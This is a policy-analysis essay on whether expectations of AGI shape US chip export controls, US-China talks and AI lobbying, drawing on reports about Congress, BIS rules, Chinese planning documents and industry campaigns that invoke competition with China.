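Congress kept the main idea of the proposed committee in the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, but renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGI remained among its subjects, and the new name accommodated officials who think advanced AI deserves attention but dislike the term "AGI" or doubt that AGI is coming.

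The bill called for a public report by 31 January 2027 and for the committee to close at the end of that year, so its sponsors took short timelines seriously enough to want an answer within about 18 months. They also treated AGI's course and adversaries' progress as open questions, whereas the commission had asked for money to race in 2024, before those questions were answered.

### Chip export controls

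Export controls on chips are the clearest preventive measure short of force that the United States has used against Chinese AI. They are meant to limit a rival's future strength. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. BIS said China was using such items to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make faster and more accurate military decisions. It also cited human rights abuses.

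Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had argued that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain basic technologies, including advanced chips. He was arguing for a general advantage, and his argument did not depend on beliefs about AGI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the chip export controls came a month before ChatGPT, and that key Biden officials became increasingly concerned about AGI afterwards. This timing counts against AGI as the main cause, but some of the people involved had been thinking about very advanced AI for years. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the groundwork for the controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and went on to lead RAND, and the White House advisers Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan.

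In March 2025, after leaving office, Buchanan told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that systems fitting the description of AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's term, and that major economic, military and intelligence capabilities would follow. The interview is good evidence that an official close to the controls came to believe AGI was near and very important. It doesn't show what he believed in 2022, or what persuaded the superiors who had to approve the policy.

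Officials could support the chip controls for different reasons. The same chip can train a model that guides missiles, one that translates intercepted messages and one that its makers hope will become AGI. Concern about any of these could lead someone to support the controls, so the policy could attract a broad coalition, and support for it was weak evidence of what its members believed.

The measure that came closest to addressing AGI was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trusted countries and companies access to the best American models and large clusters of chips. BIS also put export controls on the weights of some of the most advanced models. Weights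 are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model, so controlling them makes most sense for someone who thinks the model itself could be dangerous in a rival's hands.

Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Since then controls have moved in both directions:

| Date | Measure | Chinese access to American technology |
|---|---|---|
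| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | Government announces it will not enforce that rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | Looser |
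| January 2026 | Some advanced chips moved to case-by-case review | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance on chips for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | Clarified |
| November 2026 | Licences required for significant remote access | Tighter |

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule shows that Washington is willing to trade away export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that the suspension followed a meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea, and that in exchange China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers and arms manufacturers need. The rule covered more than AI chips, but officials who thought any technological help to China might determine the balance of power this century would probably have been less willing to bargain over it.

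The January 2026 change is harder to reconcile with a belief that AGI is near and decisive. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS would now review applications for these chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case if exporters could certify enough American supply and meet testing and security conditions. That same month, Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warns of almost unimaginable power.

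An official could still believe in AGI and approve chip sales to China, perhaps hoping that Chinese companies would keep relying on American chips instead of developing their own. But that strategy would take years to work, so it is a poor one for someone who expects the contest to be over by 2028.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on computers in other countries. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on purchases by Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. A spokesperson said it only clarified licence requirements dating from 2023 (Quartz, 2026). The November rule went further and covered renting.

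Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also extended licence requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

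"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. A chip's score is roughly how many trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H200s, while the largest American AI clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips.

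A limit this low would cover much ordinary commercial AI as well as any attempt to build AGI. Officials worried only about the most advanced training runs could have set it much higher, though a low limit also makes it harder for a laboratory to rent small amounts of computing power in many places. The limit is consistent with a general policy of denying China computing power, so it does not prove that officials feared AGI specifically.

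The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls through data centres in third countries. The release includes no forecast and does not use the term AGI. Its "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" are the same products that BIS called AI chips a few months earlier, so the title is not evidence that Washington was guarding a superintelligence.

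Unusually, the release states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This high-level attention may reflect alarm about AI, but there was a more immediate cause. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster likewise mentions worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and the intense scrutiny expected from Congress.

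Morrison Foerster sees these events as part of a longer trend in which BIS has expanded controls since 2022, "in fits and starts", to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models, which matter both militarily and economically. That is a stronger concern with advanced AI than BIS expressed in 2022. But the November rule, which tightened controls on computing power, also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, the measure most specific to very advanced AI.

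Gioino reports that a Commerce Department export-control directive on 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic, an American company, to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. Five Democratic senators later asked the administration what standards it used to judge a model a security risk and what legal authority it had for such orders. Until officials answer, people outside government cannot tell whether they feared hackers, Chinese copying or something closer to AGI.

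How much the controls hold China back is also uncertain. In the written testimony to the House China committee, Chan described how Chinese laboratories have learned to achieve more with fewer resources. DeepSeek devised a way to cut the computing and memory its models need, and other Chinese laboratories adopted it. An official who expects AGI soon may see this as a reason for tighter controls, or as a sign that controls will not work in time.

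### What Chinese plans contain

The phrase in official Chinese texts that translators render as "artificial general intelligence" can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any chatbot. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, used the phrase in April 2023 when it called for attention to the technology's development and precautions against its risks. In the newsletter High Capacity, Chan examined a set of Beijing city measures with the phrase in its title. The measures covered ordinary support for computing, data, models and applications, and Chan found the terms AI and AGI almost interchangeable.

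High Capacity notes that many Chinese company founders talk openly and often about pursuing AGI, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whom Xi met in 2025. Chinese leaders have therefore probably heard the idea first-hand, even if their plans do not include a Silicon Valley version of it.

The Wire China finds no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project-style AGI effort. After Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government put more effort into spreading the use of AI through its AI+ Initiative. In August 2025, the State Council published targets for adoption, including that AI agents and smart devices reach more than 90% of their potential use by 2030. Putting AI in factories and hospitals counts toward these targets, and China could meet them without building AGI.

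The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University takes China's AGI ambitions more seriously than other institutions do. A 2022 report that appears alongside CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes a Chinese national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, partly by pursuing "general AI" that can act autonomously in unfamiliar situations. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* includes a section on the city's own AGI initiatives, in which exposing AI to real-world problems is meant to make it more general. Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan, who were among the officials behind the 2022 controls, had all worked at CSET.

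CNAS considers four interpretations of Beijing's aims and concludes that the truth is probably a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. This is plausible for a large government. A ministry that wants more robots in factories, a city that wants investment and a laboratory that wants to build AGI can all use the same phrase in their documents. An American analyst can therefore find support for nearly any interpretation by choosing which documents to cite.

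Chinese reactions to American claims about AGI are harder to find than reactions to American AI policy. In July 2025, three days after the US AI Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. But he was speaking at an annual conference in Shanghai whose date was unrelated to the Plan, and his complaint about exclusion applies to existing AI.

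Some commentators read American policy as a bid for AGI. An essay on China-US Focus describes Trump's 2019 executive order on AI as part of a strategy for leadership in AGI, although the order was about AI generally. It also describes Stargate, a private data centre venture, as the cornerstone of an order that Biden signed a week before the venture was announced. If Chinese officials read American policy this way, they see a single determined race for AGI, even though Washington's priorities have changed repeatedly. But the essay is not a government statement, and Chinese state media's angry response to the CNAS report was about bombing data centres, which would be alarming with or without AGI.

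### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments that expect a race to AGI have reason to talk before one of them reaches it. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement concerns a specific danger, and both countries could keep it without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

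Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and CNAS reports that they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed "guardrails". CNAS recommended that Washington put AGI on the agenda, so it was evidently not certain to be included.

These talks took place between the loosening in January and the tightening in November. Within a year, the American government allowed China to buy some advanced chips, withheld others and discussed limits on the technology. This mix is normal in a relationship that also includes trade, Taiwan and rare earths, though it would look inconsistent if AGI were the only thing at stake.

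### Europe's shorter timeline

The shortest official timeline came from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes her on an earlier assumption that AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. In 2025 she said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Documents that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained reportedly traced this forecast to statements by heads of American AI companies. If so, it is an unusually direct case of a leader of similar rank to a head of government adopting a company's claim.

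The Commission also used the term in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which anticipates that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI that matches human capabilities on complex and varied tasks. American strategy documents from the same period are considerably more reserved about AGI.

Europe responded mostly by funding computing, including plans for AI "gigafactories". Negele and colleagues find that Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies' models lag the best by six to 12 months. They consider Europe unprepared for AGI and want the European Commission to begin with a report on it. The Netherlands restricts exports of the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, but it tightened those restrictions after US pressure.

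European officials explicitly claimed that AGI was imminent but did not treat a rival's AI programme as an emergency. They had other concerns, such as Russia's war in Ukraine, and little ability to stop anyone from building AGI. A region that is behind and has American protection seems to respond to such claims by investing. The United States has more to lose because it is ahead, and it can do more because it controls the chips.

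### Measures used and measures avoided

The United States has openly used spending, deregulation, export controls and negotiation, which are milder options than sabotage or air strikes. It has not bombed a Chinese data centre, and no public record shows that it has sabotaged one. Governments hide sabotage and espionage, so the lack of a record is weak evidence about either. A strike would be impossible to hide, and the absence of one is consistent with Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence makes such a war too dangerous.

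Many of the milder measures came after prominent claims about AGI. Aschenbrenner's essays appeared in June 2024, and the commission called for a Manhattan Project that November. The remote-access rule came out in 2026, in the same month that forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. But interagency rules usually take much longer than a few weeks to write, and a chip scandal was already pushing officials to act, so the timing is not evidence that the forecasts influenced the Treasury.

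A rough calculation shows how little a new control proves. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% credence that expectations of AGI drive American chip policy. A government with such expectations would tighten controls in a given year with a probability of 0.9, say, and one worried only about ordinary military uses with a probability of 0.7. After seeing the controls tighten, the observer's credence should be

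(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.36

which is hardly a change. Seeing controls loosen would matter more. The corresponding probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, and the credence falls to about 0.13. The numbers are invented, but the H200 decision is informative for this reason: ordinary rivalry and commercial interests explain it more easily than a belief that AGI is about to settle the contest.

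A document that ties a decision to a forecast would be better evidence. Roughly comparable evidence exists for the deal over rare earths, because each government publicly promised to suspend a named measure in return for the other's concession. For the chip controls, the closest evidence is Buchanan's interview, which he gave more than two years after the first controls.

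## Company incentives to invoke China

Officials hear a lot about AGI from companies that want something from the government. By invoking the race with China, a company can present its requests as matters of national security. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The record only partly supports her claim.

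### What companies can gain

Companies have used race framing to ask for many kinds of help:

- *Lighter regulation.* In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A photographer captured his notes for the hearing, which included a similar argument against breaking up Facebook, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.
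- *Federal override of state laws.* Companies would rather follow one set of national rules, especially weak ones, than the laws of 50 states.
- *Defence contracts.* The heads of Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while their companies pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI got a $249 million deal in 2022.
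- *Energy and permits.* Data centres need power plants and transmission lines, which can take a decade to approve and build.
- *Limits on foreign competitors.* If governments ban Chinese chips and models, American companies have more customers.

Companies with different products agree that the United States is in a race with China, but give officials opposite advice on how to win it. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, wants tight controls on chip exports to China, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

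Investors can profit from the argument too. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, which called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is worth over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. It gives Aschenbrenner a reason to persuade people that AGI is near, but it also suggests that he believes it, since he could lose money if he is wrong.

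### Why interested claims count for less

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a different decision than the decision-maker does. The further apart their interests are, the less information the advice can convey, because the decision-maker knows the expert has a reason to slant it. American courts apply a related idea to hearsay. They usually exclude it, but they may admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to that person's own interests that they probably wouldn't have made it unless they believed it.

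Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is close to AGI. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon would have a 95% chance of warning that China is close if that were true, and an 80% chance if it were false. Its warning would multiply the odds by 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, and raise the official's estimate to 54%. A chipmaker that would lose its Chinese customers might have a 30% chance of giving the same warning if it were true, and a 5% chance if it were false. Its warning would multiply the odds by six and raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

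These numbers are invented. The chipmaker's warning deserves that much weight only if the chipmaker knows something about Chinese AI and would actually lose something by speaking. People can also sincerely hold a belief that benefits them financially, or say something false that does them serious harm.

Some officials discount what companies tell them. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was just "a sales pitch".

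### OpenAI's requests to the Trump administration

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with 15 pages of proposals, and linked each main request to China:

| What OpenAI wanted | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
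| Export rules that promote American AI abroad, and coordinated bans on Huawei chips | Otherwise China will spread its own systems by coercing countries that need AI |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the data anyway, so without it "the race for AI is effectively over" |
| Tax credits, loans, government guarantees and faster permits for data centres and power | Otherwise investors' money will flow to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs |
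| Quicker government purchasing, and funding for custom national security models | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces |

OpenAI mentioned AGI four times, all in the first three pages, and China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. It said that American companies were approaching AGI but gave no date. The only deadline it mentioned in describing the race was China's target of leading the world in AI by 2030. Every request in the table would make as much sense to an official who thought AGI was impossible.

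The July plan resembled OpenAI's list in several respects. It discouraged state regulation, sped up infrastructure projects and promised faster government purchasing. But OpenAI's submission was one of 8,755 comments the government received, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Just Security, a law and policy site, found that submissions from companies, think tanks and civil society groups shared several themes, including energy, federal override of state laws and export controls.

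OpenAI had also tailored its pitch to the administration, opening with a quotation from Trump's January order on AI dominance and later quoting Vice President Vance's February speech in Paris. Later similarities between their positions are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI persuaded the administration. They also disagreed about the AI Diffusion Rule. OpenAI asked the government to keep the rule's three tiers of countries, with changes, but the administration abandoned the rule two months later.

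### The fight over state AI laws

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI argued that the bill could create national security risks by driving research abroad, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company positions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though possibly not because of the warnings about China. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to him opposing the bill, and the AI Now Institute quotes them summarizing the problem as its effect on California's "innovation economy".

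The industry's allies then tried to block state AI laws nationwide. On 13 May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing them, according to Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said a patchwork of state laws would "cause America to lose the AI race to China", the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported.

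On 8 May, Axios (2025) reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, was spending seven figures on a commercial called "Values". The commercial told viewers that America was in a race with China and that the country which dominated AI would "define the future". That is close to the claim that AGI would be decisive, but the quoted script does not mention AGI, a date or state laws. American Edge also told Punchbowl News that it was spending seven figures on cable and digital ads to support the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The two reports may describe some of the same spending.

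The House passed the moratorium by a single vote in May, as part of a large budget bill. In the Senate, its supporters tied it to $500 million in new broadband funding and then shortened the moratorium to five years. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did many Republican governors and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, said she would not vote for "the development of skynet". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

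That margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because senators have little reason to keep supporting a provision that is certain to lose. Even so, Samm Sacks's rule did not hold here. Supporters had invoked China for weeks, on television and in the Senate, and nearly every senator who cared about competition with China still voted to let the states regulate AI.

It is unclear whether the companies or their allies in Congress started the push. Obsolete traces the idea of a moratorium to a May 2024 post by the policy analyst Adam Thierer for the R Street Institute, which Google and Amazon help to fund. A bipartisan House task force suggested federal override that December. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for override in their submissions the following March, and TechNet, a trade group, specifically proposed a moratorium. Jason Van Beek, who lobbied against the moratorium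 for the Future of Life Institute, thinks it gained its real momentum from the call for submissions. If he is right, the companies helped get an existing idea into a bill.

Supporters kept campaigning after the defeat. That autumn, they threatened to put similar limits into the annual defence bill, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*. In November Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an executive order on a national framework, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). Kelley's (2026) *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years as part of a wider federal law.

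### Lobbying and election money

Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more in early 2026 than ever before, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Companies lobby on many subjects, so the total doesn't measure how much they spent on arguments about China.

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Its stated mission includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the super PAC soon announced it had raised $100 million, and that it set up Build American AI, a nonprofit that need not disclose its donors. Federal filings by June 2026 showed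 that it had raised over $75 million and spent $23.5 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The $100 million it announced may have included pledges.

Meta put "tens of millions" into its own super PAC to fight state AI bills that it said could hurt the country in the race with China (PYMNTS, *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills*). A former Trump aide started a separate $100 million campaign to promote the president's AI agenda, and MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* lists surpassing China among the campaign's themes.

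The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that by August 2026 AI-focused PACs on all sides had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races. It also reported that more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races. Researchers who had collected over 175 of the PACs' ads found that most did not discuss AI. Super PACs tied to OpenAI's investors spent heavily against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan. An early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to the radio station WYSU (2026).

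A politician who sees what happened to Bores may become reluctant to regulate AI without changing their mind about AI or China. Money can therefore affect policy without affecting threat perception, so anyone studying threat perception should be careful not to infer it from policy.

### Arguments with and without AGI

The companies' arguments fall into two groups, which overlap in OpenAI's submission:

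| Speaker | AGI | China | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to intelligence officials, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Billions in government funding |
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Yes, as "powerful AI" | Yes, among rivals | Chip restrictions and an alliance of democracies |
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | In the opening pages | Throughout | Five sets of policies |
| American Edge's "Values" ad, May 2025 | No | Yes | Protecting America's "competitive edge" |
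| Cruz on the moratorium, June 2025 | No | Yes | Override of state laws |
| Leading the Future's mission statement | No | Yes | Defeating supporters of restrictive policies |

AGI appears mostly in requests for extraordinary measures, such as large public investments or a blockade on chips. Campaigns for lighter regulation mostly leave it out. This makes sense, because voters who hear that a company is about to build a machine smarter than they are may ask for rules. Greene's joke about Skynet shows how easily the subject can turn a politician against the industry.

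Most of the advertising and election spending therefore promotes fear of losing to China, not the claim that AGI is near. This spending could still make officials more willing to believe that claim later, or to interpret it as a claim about China, as Dusty Johnson did at the House hearing. But it is weak evidence that companies are using short timelines to frighten Washington.

### The critics' case

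Critics of race framing say that companies use it for their own benefit and that it influences officials. They have much better evidence for the first claim.

The AI Now Institute documents companies' motive for invoking China. It describes how Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and, within fifteen months, was lobbying against a safety provision that the institute considers minor. It also recounts a 2021 letter in which twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. In *The Great AI Grift*, Glickman, Kak and West (2026) call the industry's relationship with Washington a "government-backed heist".

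But the same institute describes a case where the argument failed. In July 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to promote competition and explicitly rejected the idea that the country should tolerate monopolies at home to counter foreign ones.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, names the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and then tests three assumptions:

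1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
2. Regulation slows innovation considerably. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often help, by reducing uncertainty for companies and investors.
3. A faster but unregulated industry makes the country safer. Abiri expects it to spread tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and eventually to produce AGI that nobody can control.

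The first reply is strong if AI improves at an ordinary pace, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion would answer that the next lead might grow instead. Abiri's case against deregulation is therefore weakest against people who believe AGI is near and decisive. It works well against what the companies lobbying against state laws say in public, because they rarely argue there that an intelligence explosion is coming.

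As evidence that companies influenced officials, Abiri quotes similar statements from both. Cruz wanted to "outrace" China in innovation instead of imposing European-style rules, and Google told the White House that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. But Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in February, before the companies sent in their submissions, which makes it harder to argue that the submissions persuaded them. The companies had made similar arguments since at least 2018, however, so they could have shaped those views earlier.

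Abiri describes a comparable process in China, where officials also call AI a strategic contest and in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. China still requires companies to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and Obsolete notes that Chinese companies switched off their chatbots' image recognition during the 2025 university entrance exams to prevent cheating. These restrictions complicate American companies' common claim that rules at home give unregulated Chinese competitors an advantage.

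*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines the narrative of an AI race. Transformer quotes him as calling the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Transformer's article draws on a later paper that its author and editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article and his work are not independent sources.

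Transformer comes closest to showing influence because it traces ties between people as well as the phrases they use. Eric Schmidt's national commission on AI, which was full of industry insiders, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. Jason Matheny, who helped develop the 2022 controls, had worked at the commission. Under Trump, the ties were to different companies. His adviser Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

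These links show that people with industry connections had access to power, and in the first case that a recommendation became policy. They are weaker evidence for the title's claim that Silicon Valley "sold" the race to Washington. Chip controls cost American chipmakers sales, and Transformer traces much of the thinking behind them to research institutes funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Presidents choose advisers who already agree with them, so Trump may have hired Kratsios and Krishnan because of their views.

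Officials also invoked China to get what they wanted from companies. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology firms to work with the military. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described belief in a race with China as a rare point of agreement between Trump and Biden, and as the reason Washington had little interest in regulating AI. A belief this widespread must have several sources, including China's own plans and military build-up.

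Companies' claims about China can be self-interested and still be true. OpenAI was seeking help when it told the White House that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. Abiri opposes nearly everything OpenAI asked for but relies on the same trend. The claim that Beijing is racing specifically to AGI has weaker support. Transformer notes that China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

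The race framing may do harm in Beijing even if it doesn't sway American officials. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the US released its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told the group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but American security officials would probably react similarly to a Chinese plan with such an opening.

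### Companies that asked for limits

The companies disagreed about the proposed moratorium on state laws. In a June 2025 *New York Times* article, Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave the country with neither state nor federal rules. Anthropic lobbied against it. Microsoft had not asked for federal override in its submission either, though the Financial Times reported that a lobbyist working for Microsoft and others was pushing for the moratorium.

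Some of Anthropic's conduct falls short of the critics' standards. It belongs to TechNet, the trade group that proposed a moratorium. It told the White House in 2025 that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies, and asked for the removal of barriers to rapid AI deployment. In 2023, Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries.

In 2026 the requests changed. Company employees published their open letter on slowing automated AI research, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed binding rules:

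- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, with outside evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block dangerous training runs or releases
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one

Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards work before building more capable systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on 2 December in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

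David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. In September, he had similarly suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the companies just wanted to protect their market position.

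Sacks has a point, because a large company can pay for audits that might ruin a small one, and if every company has to wait 90 days, the leader keeps its lead. If Amodei's rules would profit Anthropic, his warning doesn't go against the company's interest as it appears to, and officials should give it less weight. Brockman helped start a super PAC that fights state regulation, while his company calls for limits. The two positions are compatible if he wants a federal law that replaces the states' rules.

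Capture explains some of the proposals better than others. A company that only wanted to shut out small competitors could ask for an expensive licence. It would have little reason to give officials the power to block its own next model, or to let outside evaluators into its offices. Asking for delay also undermines the industry's most useful argument, because a company that says the country can wait 90 days will find it harder to claim that a state safety law would let China win. Amodei reduces this tension by asking for tight chip controls, which are meant to slow China as well. Employees who own shares in their companies could also lose money from a slowdown.

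Transformer describes Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, some of which could lose from stricter rules. His interests do not disprove his argument, just as Amodei's do not disprove the claim that AI has become dangerous. Officials still have to assess what the models can do and whether the proposed rules would make them safer.

The calls for limits also test how much influence the companies have. In September 2026, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting political intransigence, and that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. The following month, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing political liability and said Washington was losing patience with them. The same companies had been better received when they asked for fewer rules and faster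 permits, which the administration already favoured.

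## Officials' doubts about AGI claims

Whether doubt about AGI warnings protects against rash decisions depends on what the official doubts. One official may dismiss a warning because AGI seems decades away. Another may expect AGI within two years but dismiss the warning because they think every large country will soon have it. Journalists would call both sceptics, but a laboratory breakthrough would unsettle only the official who thought AGI was far off.

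### Four kinds of doubt

| Doubt | What it weakens | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is not near | The feeling that time is short | Long-term worry about China |
| AGI will spread too slowly to shift power suddenly | The fear of waking up to a much stronger rival | Competition over who adopts AI faster |
| The first country with AGI will not keep its lead | The case for stopping a rival at any cost | Fear of accidents, misuse or the AI itself |
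| The speaker has an interest in the claim | Trust in the forecast | Any belief that comes from other evidence |

Doubt about timing makes waiting attractive, but it is also the doubt that events can remove fastest.

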